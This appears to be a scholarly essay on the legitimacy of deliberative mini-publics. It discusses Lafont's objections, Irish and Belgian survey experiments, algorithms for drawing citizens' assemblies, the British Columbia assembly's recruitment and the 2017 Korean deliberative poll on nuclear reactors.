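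Under a compromise called semi-blind deference, someone can accept a panel's recommendation without looking further if it confirms what she already thinks. If it contradicts her view, or if she is undecided, she should consult other sources and examine the panel's reasons. She should also look more closely if the panel split narrowly, such as 52% to 48%, because this suggests that well-informed people still disagree.

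Lafont finds this advice sensible but doesn't count following it as blind deference, because people who follow it end up using their own judgement. The harder case is a citizen with no opinion who votes in a referendum as the panel recommends without looking at its reasons. If enough people did this, she warns, they might raise support for a measure from 65% to 80%. Its opponents would then appear to face overwhelming public agreement, although many who voted for it had never considered the arguments. She doesn't object in this way to voters who take their cue from a party, since they chose the party for its values.

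### Whether binding assemblies could answer to the public

Another defence accepts that decisions must be justified to the public and holds that binding assemblies could justify theirs. Learning about energy policy does not make a panel member part of the elite, and she will soon be back at work and living under the decision. Members can also be held accountable without the threat of dismissal. In ancient Athens, officials chosen by lot had to account for their conduct when they left office. A modern assembly could stream its sessions, explain its conclusions and ask the public to comment on drafts. On this view, a country could have several binding assemblies on different subjects, each with repeated rounds of consultation, and people would follow their work more closely because the decisions would be binding.

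These would be good habits for any assembly, but they do not fully answer the argument. Members can remain ordinary people and still reach an opinion that most of their neighbours reject. Consultation might persuade some neighbours, but the assembly would still bind the rest, who could not remove its members. It is also only a guess that binding power would make people pay attention.

A more difficult objection is that Lafont seems inconsistent in defending judicial review, which allows unelected judges to strike down laws, while denying binding power to a panel that resembles the public much better. She replies that citizens can start a court case themselves, and that the court has to give reasons, which the losing side can use to reopen the argument later. She does not object to every kind of binding power, and welcomes a scheme in which citizens choose the proposals and an assembly decides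 which of them go on to parliament.

Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, says that a decision can be legitimate even if it is mistaken, provided that citizens who think it wrong can still recognise it as reasonable.

People whose party has lost an election have little reason to expect that the new government will decide as they would, but they can campaign to replace it. If parliaments and courts are acceptable because people can contest and reverse their decisions, a mini-public whose decisions people could challenge in the same way might be acceptable too. In the Korean case, the small size of the panel may then matter less than how hard its decision is to reverse. A later government can repeal a tax, but closing a reactor does not recover the money spent building it or remove the used fuel.

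### Trusting the procedure

In *Should Citizens Trust their Randomly Selected Peers?*, Ballangé (2024) agrees with Lafont that people should not trust a mini-public merely because its members are "like you and me". Ballangé argues that outsiders should trust it only if its deliberations were open to them throughout and its members can justify the conclusions to people who were not there.

In 2007 a deliberative poll called Tomorrow's Europe asked its members how European countries should pay for pensions. They could favour letting more immigrants into the labour market, making it more attractive to work longer, raising the retirement age or encouraging people to have more children. Taxing the wealthiest was not an option. The most popular option was making it more attractive to work longer, but an outsider who knew only this result would not know that the organisers had left out an alternative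 she might have preferred.

On Lafont's view, an outsider who examines the panel's reasons is trusting herself. But she can check the panel's procedure without checking every argument. Even if she has no time to study pensions, she could find out who wrote the questions and which experts spoke. If the answers are satisfactory, she has a reason to think the panel worked honestly, so her trust is not reflectively blind. She may still have no reason to think that its majority shares her values.

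Being open about how a panel works may make it more deserving of trust without making people trust it more. In a survey experiment, Már and Gastil (2021) found that specific information about a mini-public's design did not raise its perceived legitimacy. One result suggested that people trusted a panel less if they knew it had heard balanced testimony from both sides. Yet mini-publics improved voters' knowledge and swayed their opinions more than a conventional voter pamphlet did, largely regardless of how much voters trusted them. So people can apparently use a panel's work as information without deferring to it, which is close to the role Lafont would give it.

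### When the authorities follow or ignore the advice

In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) tested how outsiders react to a panel when they dislike the final decision. They surveyed 1,309 Irish citizens online in December 2020 and January 2021. Many respondents were familiar with the idea because Ireland had already held several official assemblies.

Respondents first said whether they favoured a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, which would replace most other benefits and require higher taxes. They then read about an imaginary decision on the proposal. One third read that no mini-public had taken part, another third that a mini-public had recommended what they wanted, and the rest that it had recommended the opposite. Half read that parliament made the final decision, and the other half that voters made it in a referendum.

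The researchers then told every respondent that the decision had gone against them, because people who get what they want tend to regard almost any procedure as fair. As a result, the panel had always opposed the respondent's view when the authorities followed its advice, and had always supported that view when they ignored the advice.

Respondents answered three questions about the fairness of the procedure and two about their willingness to accept the decision, and the researchers combined the answers into two scales from 0 to 10. The average scores, calculated from the published regression results, were:

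| Final decision and measure | No mini-public | Advice followed | Advice ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, fairness | 4.7 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Parliament, acceptance | 5.5 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Referendum, fairness | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Referendum, acceptance | 6.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

Averaged over both ways of making the final decision, a panel whose advice the authorities followed raised perceived fairness by 0.96 points and acceptance by 0.58. These effects are 37% and 22% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A panel whose advice they ignored raised perceived fairness by 0.45 points, or 17% of a standard deviation, and had no statistically significant effect on acceptance.

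Respondents who lost when the decision followed the panel's recommendation were more willing to accept the result than those who lost without any panel, which is evidence of at least mild deference. The panel's effects came mainly from respondents with little trust in politicians, so it may have reassured them partly because its members were not politicians.

Holding a referendum made a bigger difference, raising fairness ratings by about 1.5 points and acceptance by about 1.15. Respondents who lost a referendum held without a panel rated the process fairer, on average, than those who lost when parliament followed a panel's advice. A likely reason is that a referendum gives everyone a say. This fits Lafont's emphasis on participation, though people can vote in a referendum without giving one another reasons.

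Ignoring the panel did no measurable harm in Ireland, but Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, found that ignoring a panel can reduce political support. Some of their 3,102 respondents in Belgium read about a government that set up a panel to make recommendations on transport, then adopted all, some or none of them. Others read about government decisions on the same subject made without a panel. The researchers measured political support by asking what respondents thought of the decision-maker, the process and the outcome. Support tended to be higher than it was without a panel when the government adopted everything, and lower when it adopted nothing.

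Differences between the experiments might explain the conflicting results. The Belgian survey also asked people to judge the decision-maker, and a government may look worse if it asks citizens for advice and then ignores it. In the Irish experiment, the decision always went against the respondents, and a panel that took their side may have been some consolation even though it was overruled.

If the Belgian result holds more widely, elected officials are less free to reject a panel's advice than they appear. Officials who expect to lose support by rejecting it may accept it without being convinced, or may decide not to ask a panel for advice at all.

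### When the panel does not resemble the public

In *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, Germann then ran a similar experiment that varied the panel's membership. In November and December 2022, 1,308 Irish residents read about the same basic income proposal. Parliament always decided against the respondent's view, and when there was a panel, it had advised this decision. Some respondents read that the panel closely mirrored the adult population. Others read that it had too many university graduates, or too many people who had started out disagreeing with the respondent, and saw the exact figures. The table gives each panel's effect compared with a decision by parliament alone.

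| Panel | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Graduates over-represented by 5 percentage points | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| People who disagree with the respondent over-represented by 5 points | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Graduates over-represented by 20 points | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| People who disagree with the respondent over-represented by 20 points | −0.01 | −0.01 |

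The gain of 0.17 from a representative panel is about 60% of a standard deviation. This is fairly close to the most comparable result in the earlier Irish experiment, where a panel whose advice parliament followed raised perceived fairness by about 47% of a standard deviation.

The loss of the whole benefit in the last row is reasonable, because if a panel began with far too many people from the other side, its vote against a respondent is weak evidence of what a fair sample would have decided. The reaction to the smaller biases is more troubling for organisers. A five-point error roughly halved the gain in perceived fairness, yet even a fair lottery for 100 members would misrepresent an evenly divided public by at least that much about a third of the time.

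Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that outsiders support a mini-public and its outcomes more when they see its members as "people like them". Lafont, who thinks resemblance is a poor reason to defer, replies that the result depends on what people mean by "like me". She notes that respondents in the study behind that article did not think it enough for the members to be ordinary citizens. They wanted some members who shared the trait most relevant to the issue, but also members from the opposing camp.

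Germann's findings fit this reading. People objected to too many opponents on a panel, but graduates did not respond more favourably than others to a panel with too many graduates. Respondents seem to have wanted a fair mixture more than a panel of people like themselves.

### When AI helps to run the deliberation

These experiments all described human panels deliberating without AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) note that researchers know little about what the public thinks of AI in deliberation, where it might summarise contributions, moderate discussions or check facts. In a preregistered survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany, they found that people viewed deliberation less favourably when AI was involved, an effect they call the "AI penalty".

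The penalty applies to AI that assists human deliberators. People might object more strongly to an assembly of AI personas, since it would lack the ordinary citizens whom respondents in the other studies seem to value. That is a conjecture, and opinions about AI may have changed since this study appeared in March 2025. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues at the University of Turku, describes a randomised experiment on AI-assisted deliberation itself. Such an experiment can show how AI affects a discussion, but outsiders may still distrust a discussion that went well.

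### Acceptance and the right to decide

Germann's claim that legitimacy is fundamentally a belief works as a definition of perceived legitimacy. But Lafont points out that nobody's perceptions, including those of political scientists and philosophers, can settle whether outsiders ought to defer.

Germann found that respondents accepted a decision less readily when they learned that the panel was unrepresentative. Organisers could therefore raise acceptance by hiding the bias, but this would not give the panel any more right to decide. They might not even need to hide it. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had too many middle-class, upper-class and highly educated members. Germann observes that the Irish media have hardly discussed this, so some of the public's acceptance may depend on not knowing about the bias.

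Low acceptance is no more reliable a guide than high acceptance, since Már and Gastil's respondents apparently trusted a panel less because of a feature that many would consider a virtue.

The decisions in the experiments were also hypothetical, so nobody in Ireland lost a benefit or paid more tax because of the vote on a basic income. Both Irish surveys drew attention to the decision-making procedure shortly before respondents judged it, whereas someone who reads a news report about a new tax may never think about how the government chose it. Germann cites earlier research in which scenario experiments agreed well with field experiments and observational studies, so the answers are probably not meaningless. But they record what people felt within minutes of reading a short text. To learn whether acceptance lasts, researchers would have to question the same people again after they had paid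 the higher taxes, or after they had lived near the working reactor for several years.

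## How members are chosen

People react badly to skewed panels, so organisers have a practical as well as a moral reason to choose members carefully. Most use a civic lottery, which selects members at random, usually with quotas so that the group matches the population on chosen traits. The aim is descriptive representation, in which members stand for a population by resembling it, without having to win its votes or follow its instructions.

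The organisers of a mini-public usually cannot summon people as a court summons jurors, so they hold two draws. The first decides who is invited, and the second chooses the panel from those who volunteer. The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly's *Making Every Vote Count* (2004) records both draws in detail for the province's assembly on electoral reform.

### From the voters' list to the panel

The organisers first had to define the population. The assembly's terms of reference required members to be drawn from the provincial voters' list, so anyone missing from it could not be chosen. To reduce the gaps in the list, the election agency ran a one-month registration campaign, and 75,000 people contacted it to register or update their details. Ratner reports in *British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly* that the rules also excluded people who were not fluent in English, recent politicians and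 candidates, and residents who were not citizens, although all of them would live under the governments that any new voting system produced.

The agency then drew 200 names at random in each of the province's 79 electoral districts. Half were women, and the mix of ages matched the district's. Too few people replied, so staff sent more letters to the groups that were short of volunteers. In all, they sent 23,034 letters and received 1,715 positive replies, a rate of about 7%. That is higher than the usual 2% to 5% reported in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021).

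Organisers in some countries cannot draw names from a single national list. German municipalities hold the population registers, so the organisers of a national assembly must first decide which towns to draw names from. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) studies this problem with data from Germany's assembly on nutrition. French organisers have dialled telephone numbers at random.

In British Columbia, staff next invited up to ten women and ten men from each district to a local meeting. Of the 1,441 people they invited, 964 came, and 50 of those withdrew after staff explained the workload. Staff sealed the remaining names in envelopes and drew one woman and one man for each district, which made 158 members.

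The final draw set the balance of sexes and districts but did not account for age, which had been used only to choose whom to invite. The table shows each age group's percentage share at successive stages.

| Stage | 18–24 | 25–39 | 40–55 | 56–70 | 71 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult population | 11 | 26 | 32 | 17 | 14 |
| People who replied | 11 | 23 | 36 | 23 | 7 |
| People at the meetings | 9 | 26 | 35 | 23 | 7 |
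| Members drawn | 7 | 24 | 35 | 28 | 6 |

About 10% of the letters to people aged 56 to 70 got a positive reply, compared with about 4% of those to people over 70. The younger group was therefore already too large before the final draw, which happened to enlarge it further.

Giving every district two seats also made people's chances unequal. The North Coast district had about 19,000 adults and Vancouver-Burrard about 50,000, so an adult in North Coast started with roughly two and a half times the chance of a seat.

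Staff noticed that the draw had apparently selected no Aboriginal members, although several Aboriginal people had come to the meetings. When they checked, they found one member who had Indian status through marriage and another who had recently discovered Métis ancestry. The chair got the government's permission to add two seats. Staff then wrote to everyone who had attended a meeting but had not been drawn, identified those with active ties to an Aboriginal community or organisation, and selected one woman and one man of them.

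Members also withdrew in eight districts before the assembly began, and staff drew replacements from the unused names in the same districts. Once it had begun, Ratner reports, the organisers would have replaced members only if more than a quarter had left. Only one resigned in eleven months.

### Sampling error and self-selection

A panel can misrepresent the public because of bad luck in the draw or because of who volunteers. Adding members reduces the effect of luck but does not correct for differences between people who volunteer and those who don't.

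To see the effect of luck alone, suppose that half the public supports a proposal and that everyone whose name comes up agrees to serve. For a share *p* of the public and a panel of *n* people, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 160, this comes to about 8 percentage points. In roughly 95 draws out of 100, supporters would make up between 42% and 58% of the panel. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the panel's size, so halving the margin to 4 points would take 640 people.

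Now suppose that 9% of supporters volunteer but only 6% of opponents do. If the organisers send 10,000 letters to an evenly split public, 450 supporters and 300 opponents will reply, so 60% of the volunteers will be supporters. A random panel of 160 would then have about 96 supporters and 64 opponents. If the organisers sent more letters and drew a panel ten times as large, it would still be about 60% supporters, and the smaller margin of error would make that wrong figure look more precise.

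Demographic quotas may not correct this. If supporters are more likely than opponents to volunteer by the same factor at every age and level of education, organisers can match the census on both traits and still get a panel that is 60% supporters. Quotas help when a trait is related to the opinion, but often only partly. Suppose 80% of younger people and 20% of older people support the proposal, and the two groups are the same size. With the same response rates, about 86% of the younger volunteers and 27% of the older ones will be supporters. A panel with equal numbers from each group will be about 56% supporters, so the age quota removes only about a third of the error.

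*Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on Equality by Lot, expresses doubt that quotas make up for a very unrepresentative group of volunteers. The problem is more serious if willingness to serve is related to opinions on the issue, and organisers seldom know whether it is. The two may well have been related in British Columbia, where people content with the voting system had less reason to give up a year of weekends to reconsider it, and the lottery had no quota on opinions about it. Ratner sat in on a discussion group during the first weekend and found its members already sympathetic to less adversarial politics, though by then they had heard a lecture on the subject.

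Chance alone also seems unlikely to explain the shortage of Aboriginal members. Aboriginal people made up roughly 4% of the province's population, and a fair draw of 158 people would include nobody from a group of that size only about once in 600 times.

### Drawing a panel that meets the quotas

Many organisers now apply quotas to the final draw, setting a minimum and a maximum number of members for each group. In an example from Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, a 100-member panel for Wisconsin might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, with 30 to 36 college graduates across the whole panel.

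Such quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance. Suppose 40% of a population has a degree, but 75 of the 100 volunteers do. A representative panel of 20 needs 8 graduates and 12 non-graduates, so each graduate has an 11% chance of a seat and each non-graduate a 48% chance.

When quotas cover only one trait, organisers can hold a separate draw for each group. Finding even one panel that meets all the quotas becomes a hard computing problem when they cover six or seven overlapping traits. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that runs civic lotteries, used to rely on a program called Legacy. It filled the seats one by one, choosing at random among people whose selection seemed unlikely to break a quota later. It usually found a panel, but it left some volunteers with almost no chance of selection, especially those who belonged to several groups that were overrepresented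 among the volunteers.

Flanigan and colleagues designed an algorithm that controls these chances directly. Suppose *n* people volunteer for *k* seats. A panel is valid if, for every group *g* with a quota,

minimum for g ≤ number of members from g ≤ maximum for g.

The algorithm assigns each valid panel *P* a probability λ(P). Volunteer *i*'s chance of a seat is the total probability of the panels that include her:

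π(i) = Σ λ(P), summed over all valid panels P that contain i.

These chances always add up to *k*, so the average is k/n. Organisers use the version called Leximin, which makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

There are too many valid panels to list, so the program starts with a few and works out the fairest lottery among them. It then keeps adding valid panels that would make the lottery fairer. When no such panel exists, it draws one panel from the final lottery.

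Flanigan and colleagues compared the two programs on the volunteers for ten real panels. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of being chosen was 6.4%. Legacy gave at least one of them a chance of 0.03% or less, while Leximin gave everyone at least 2.6%. Legacy left some people with a chance close to zero in nine of the ten panels. Under Leximin, the lowest chance ranged from 26% to 65% of the panel's average. For the median panel, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under Legacy than anyone had under Leximin.

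The method also allows a public draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted the algorithm's result into a numbered list of 1,000 panels, some duplicated, and used lottery machines to pick one by drawing a number from 000 to 999. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that her chance of being chosen was 4.7%.

These gains in fairness apply only among people who have already volunteered, not to those who ignored the letter. If 60% of the pool supports a proposal, the algorithm cannot account for this unless the organisers ask volunteers for their views. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that quotas on single traits can also miss combinations, such as young women. A panel of 40 could meet its quotas of 20 women and 20 people under 45 even if every woman on it was over 45.

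### Volunteers who misreport themselves

Raising the lowest chances of selection gives volunteers a reason to lie. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that Leximin raises the lowest chances but doesn't limit the highest. A volunteer who guesses which kind of person the panel badly needs, and falsely claims to be one, may therefore be able to guarantee herself a seat. Another rule, Minimax, keeps the highest chance as low as possible, which removes much of the incentive to lie but often leaves many volunteers with no chance of selection.

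Baharav and Flanigan's compromise, which they call Goldilocks, chooses the lottery that minimises

(highest chance / average chance) + γ × (average chance / lowest chance),

where γ sets how much the low chances matter relative to the high ones. On data from real assemblies, it nearly matched Leximin's lowest chance and Minimax's highest chance at the same time.

A later algorithm, presented in *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026), in its basic form makes every valid panel equally likely and largely gives up on equalising individual chances. The effect is the same as drawing whole panels blindly until one meets every quota. The algorithm worked on 78 of 86 real lotteries. Individual chances were less equal than under Leximin but more equal than under Legacy.

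De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can protect better against misreporting than theirs. Their panels also tended to include more varied combinations of traits than leximin's. Leximin draws from a fairly short list of panels, so some groups of volunteers may serve together nearly always or never. When the researchers removed one set of quotas, such as those for age, the new method was more likely than leximin to satisfy them by chance.

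All these methods limit what a volunteer can gain by lying, but none of them detects the lie. Organisers cannot check her opinions against a document, as they can her age.

### When members drop out

A panel chosen to be balanced may become unbalanced if members drop out before the first session. In data from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, Assos and colleagues found that members dropped out more often if they were young, Indigenous or from a racial minority, or if they had insecure housing or little schooling. A likely reason is that people with little money find it harder to cope when childcare falls through or an employer changes a shift.

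By then it is too late to recruit anyone new, so organisers choose alternates in advance. Some choose a complete second panel, which is expensive. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate how likely each member is to drop out, simulate 300 possible sets of dropouts, and pick the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In simulations where the program was given the true likelihoods, a group of alternates half the size of the panel worked as well as having every remaining volunteer on standby.

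Results were less clear for actual dropouts from three American assemblies. The new methods generally did better than the usual ones, but in two of the three cases the best method was a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out. In one of those cases, only one person had dropped out. The historical data may have been too poor to predict who would drop out.

Members may also drop out together, for example because of bad weather or a failed email. In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) therefore choose a panel that should stay close to its quotas even under the worst pattern of dropouts consistent with rough dropout estimates. Their method also lets organisers set limits on each volunteer's chance of selection, whereas the method Assos and colleagues use often makes a particular person certain to be selected. Stricter limits leave the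 panel further from its quotas after dropouts. Gambhir and colleagues also found that preparing for too much uncertainty tends to give worse results than preparing for too little.

Almost no members of British Columbia's assembly dropped out once it began. The assembly's report suggests that members felt committed because they had repeatedly confirmed their interest, though nobody studied this. If that is right, asking people to confirm repeatedly reduces dropouts but also strengthens self-selection, because each request gives less enthusiastic people another chance to leave.

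### What resemblance is for

Supporters of civic lotteries disagree about what a panel gains by resembling the public. Fishkin wants the panel's views to statistically represent what an informed public would think, so the panel needs to be large. A margin of error of 5 points requires about 385 members, and 3 points requires nearly 1,100. Quotas are welcome on any trait related to opinion.

Others care most that everyone has an equal chance to serve. Flanigan and colleagues quote the theorist Engelstad, who called this "[t]he strongest normative argument in favour of sortition". A seat carries some political power, and no citizen has a better claim to it than another. On this view, accurate representation matters less, and a panel of 20 can be as fair as one of 500. Each person's chance is tiny either way. In British Columbia, which had about 2.8 million adults, roughly one in 18,000 got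 a seat. Holding many assemblies would spread the opportunity more widely than adding a few dozen seats to one.

Quotas can serve this ideal even though they give volunteers unequal chances in the final draw. Someone from a group that rarely replies needs a better chance in that draw to have the same overall chance as everyone else, counted from before the letters go out. In the earlier example, graduates are 40% of the population and receive 40% of the seats, even though a graduate who volunteers is much less likely to be chosen than a non-graduate who does.

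A third view is that a panel should include minority perspectives that the majority would otherwise overlook. Proportional numbers may not achieve this. A group that makes up 2% of the population has a 45% chance of having no member on a random panel of 40, and about a 4% chance on a panel of 160. A proportional quota would give it one seat out of 40, but one person can hardly show how much the group's members disagree. Giving the group four seats would help, but 2% of the population would then cast 10% of the votes.

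An EU-funded project, EU-CIEMBLY, argues that being present is not enough, because the usual ways of speaking in a meeting can silence some members. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) describes the project's three pilot assemblies. In Colchester, England, affected communities helped to set the agenda. A national pilot tests different ways of recruiting members and choosing content, and a transnational one creates a separate forum for people across Europe deeply affected by housing insecurity. Such a forum may bring out experiences that a mixed panel would miss, but its conclusions cannot be used to estimate what Europeans in general would think.

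British Columbia's two additional seats make more sense as an attempt to ensure that Aboriginal people were present than as an attempt to make the assembly statistically representative. The seats made up little more than 1% of the assembly, and staff looked for people involved in Aboriginal communities, not just people with Aboriginal ancestry.

How much these aims conflict depends on what the panel produces. A deliberative poll publishes percentages, so extra seats for a small group distort its main result unless the organisers adjust the figures afterwards. In a citizens' assembly that writes joint recommendations, a few extra members may improve the discussion without changing the outcome of any vote that isn't close.

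### Quotas on attitudes

Organisers can also set quotas on what people think. Assos and colleagues note that quotas usually include some measure of political opinion, such as party. The organisers of the 2017 Korean panel balanced its members on their initial view of the reactors, as well as on sex and age.

Organisers who want a statistical mirror of the public can correct for self-selection directly by choosing members according to their opinions. If 450 volunteers favour a proposal and 300 oppose it, but the public is evenly split, the organisers can draw 80 from each side. The census does not record opinions, so they have to estimate the public split from a survey, which has a margin of error and may also attract unrepresentative respondents. The opponents who volunteer may also differ from those who don't, perhaps because they are more willing to compromise.

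Someone who values an equal chance to serve may object that a citizen's chance of a seat should not depend on her opinions. In this example, supporters who volunteer have an 18% chance and opponents who volunteer have a 27% chance. But the organisers wrote to 5,000 people on each side and seated 80 from each, so everyone who received a letter had the same 1.6% chance on average. The stronger objection is that the quota rewards lying. A supporter who poses as an opponent improves her chance of a seat, and if enough people do this, the panel will only look balanced.

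People who care about minority perspectives may find "for" and "against" too crude as categories for choosing members. One person might oppose a reactor because she lives beside it, and another because he expects it to raise his electricity bill. A quota on opinions would treat them as interchangeable, while a quota for nearby residents would ensure that the panel heard from people like her. But if only 3% of the public holds a certain view, a quota on opinions could guarantee that someone on the panel can explain it.

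Labelling members by opinion may also encourage them to defend a side when they are supposed to be open to changing their minds. Organisers can reduce this risk by asking about opinions early, among other questions, and not telling members how they were classified.

An attitude quota is easiest to justify when the panel faces a single yes-or-no question, such as whether to finish or abandon two reactors, and a good survey shows how the public divides on it. It is harder to justify for an open question, such as how a country should produce its electricity in 2040, because the organisers would have to decide which camps exist before the members had discussed the options.

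## What deliberation changes

The members of the Korean reactor panel began their programme on 13 September 2017 and gave their final answers on 15 October. Other people chose what they read, which experts they heard and how long they could talk. Even a perfectly representative panel can reach a biased conclusion if those choices favour one side.

### Why the government called the poll

Moon announced the exercise on 19 June 2017, at a ceremony to close Kori 1, the country's first commercial reactor. He had pledged to stop Shin Kori 5 and 6, but doing so would have been costly. Participedia, an online collection of public participation case studies, records complaints that money had already been spent and that local people expected jobs and other benefits. World Nuclear News reported that the operator estimated a three-month pause would cost about 100 billion won ($88 million).

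A nuclear safety commission had formal authority over restarting the work, and the government asked it to follow the panel's recommendation (Kim, Lee and Lim, 2018, *A Study on the deliberative poll in decision making process*). Moon had said he would accept the outcome unconditionally.

Huang, Chen and Park (2021) argue in *Democratic innovations as a party tool* that ruling parties use such exercises for their own ends. An environmental campaigner they interviewed passed on the criticism that the poll let Moon drop his pledge without taking the blame. The result went against that pledge, which seems to be evidence against manipulation. Huang and colleagues reply that neither outcome would have hurt the government, because it could attribute a retreat to public opinion and keep its long-term aim of phasing out nuclear power. Their argument is hard to test because it fits either outcome,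 though it may explain why a president would make such a risky promise.

### Who controls what the members hear

The government kept control of the question and the timetable. It asked only whether to finish the two reactors, not whether the country should use nuclear power. According to Huang and colleagues, it set the three-month limit so that the poll would not delay the ministry's next electricity plan. The choice of question mattered a great deal because most members also wanted less nuclear power in the long run. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, notes that Japanese media presented the result as a rejection of Moon's phase-out. If the government had asked only about the long term, supporters of the phase-out could have claimed victory.

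A nine-member commission ran the process. The prime minister appointed its chair. Expert institutions nominated 29 candidates for the other eight seats, and the pro- and anti-nuclear camps struck out 12 of them. Energy specialists and people with a direct stake could not serve. These rules made it harder for either camp to call the commission biased, but they meant the commissioners had to rely on others for technical judgement.

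The two camps did much of their bargaining in a council, with three representatives each, that helped to settle the questionnaire, the discussion rules, the topics and the speakers. They even disagreed about whether a voice actor should record the online lectures. Kim and colleagues think that meeting in private helped, because the public saw few of the quarrels and kept trusting the commission. But privacy also kept outsiders from seeing what each camp had conceded, and Ballangé wants outsiders to be able to make that kind of check. Opposing camps are good at catching each other's tricks, but they have no reason to defend an option that neither wants, such as finishing only one of the reactors.

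On 28 September the commission posted a 70-page booklet to the members. The commission wrote the two background chapters, and each camp wrote a chapter making its own case. A random half of the copies had the camps' chapters in reverse order. Participedia reports that experts checked the figures but not the arguments, so a chapter could mislead readers even if all its figures were correct. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which wanted to finish the reactors, complained about how its side's 19 objections to the other camp's text were handled. By its count, two were accepted in the final booklet, five were dealt with in footnotes and twelve were ignored. That is one party's account, and its side won anyway, but someone had to decide which objections to print.

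Members could also watch 11 online lectures and send questions to experts from both sides. When members complained that some answers were late or slanted, staff told the experts to limit each answer to ten lines and name the source of their data.

The panel then met in Cheonan from 13 to 15 October for four sessions. In each one, speakers from both camps gave presentations, members talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and then the whole panel questioned the speakers. A speaker had two minutes to answer, the other camp had two to rebut, and the speaker then had one to reply.

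A private consortium chose the 53 moderators, some of them inexperienced. A moderator can tilt a discussion through small decisions, such as who speaks next or when to move on, although the organisers wanted these moderators to let the groups run themselves. In an hour, each of nine or ten members could speak for about six minutes, and each group also had to agree on a question for each camp. Many members complained that this left too little time for discussion. Kim and colleagues mention ten questions for each side in a session. If that is right, only about ten of the roughly 50 groups could have their question put to each side, and whoever picked the questions decided which doubts the speakers had to address.

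Members have more control in Fishkin's own design. Before the Korean poll, he recommended in *Why deliberative polling?* (Korea JoongAng Daily) that experts give no speeches and only answer questions from the small groups. The Korean organisers, who designed their version without him, let the camps speak first.

The order of presentations may matter too. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, found that many written comments in the final survey called for help for people living near the plant, which the booklet and debates had barely covered. The campaign against the reactors had raised the subject in a presentation just before the survey, and Kim and Yim conclude that members gave too much weight to what they had heard last. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group that missed the presentation. The survey also asked what the government should do if it cancelled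 the project, and compensation is an obvious answer. According to Kim and colleagues, people living near the plant could not join the panel, so the presentation may have made up for an omission.

### Four surveys and one headline figure

A deliberative poll is partly an experiment. Its organisers treat the change between the first and last surveys as the effect of deliberation. In Korea, the commission first surveyed 20,006 people by telephone and chose 500 members from those who volunteered. It surveyed the members again at an orientation meeting, on their arrival in Cheonan and at the end, when 471 remained.

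The commission announced that 59.5% were for finishing the reactors. But *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, which compares the real panel with AI agents, puts support at 57.0% in the first survey, 59.3% in the third and 59.2% in the fourth. Both sets of figures are right. The percentages in the commission's published results, which include undecided members, show how they fit together:

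| Survey | Finish | Stop | Undecided | Finish, among those choosing a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, by telephone | 36.6 | 27.6 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| Third, on arrival in Cheonan | 44.7 | 30.7 | 24.6 | 59.3 |
| Fourth, at the end | 57.2 | 39.4 | 3.3 | 59.2 |
| Fourth, with no undecided option | 59.5 | 40.5 | n/a | 59.5 |

In the last survey, the commission asked the question in two ways. When members could say they were undecided, 57.2% chose finishing and 39.4% chose stopping, so finishing had 59.2% of those who made a choice (57.2 / (57.2 + 39.4)). When everyone had to choose, 59.5% chose finishing, so the undecided members split about two to one in favour of it.

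Kim and Yim counted the individual answers and got 275 to 196, which is only 58.4%. The commission probably weighted the answers to correct for imbalances in the panel. VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors* puts the commission's margin of error at 3.6 points. The usual formula gives 4.4 points for 471 people, so the smaller margin also suggests some statistical adjustment.

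The table shows that support for finishing rose by more than 20 points and support for stopping by nearly 12, but the balance between the two sides moved by only about two points. Most of the change came from people who began without an opinion and acquired one. Isozaki likewise found that a majority of the initially undecided ended up in favour of finishing. Some people may also have switched in opposite directions, which totals like these would not show. Jung (2017), in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*, reports the commission's chair as saying that many members in their twenties and thirties had changed their views.

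Members rated safety the most important consideration, at 6.7 out of 7, ahead of a stable electricity supply at 6.3. Isozaki suggests that they wanted to move away from nuclear power but voted to finish the reactors because they did not think renewable energy could replace it immediately. The government responded on 24 October by confirming that construction would resume, and it also published a plan to cut the number of reactors to 14 by 2038.

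### Information, discussion and outside events

Before-and-after surveys cannot show what would have happened without the deliberation. A scandal or an accident might change everyone's mind during the same weeks. Fishkin therefore advised the Koreans to interview a control group, taken from the original 20,000, at the time of the final meeting.

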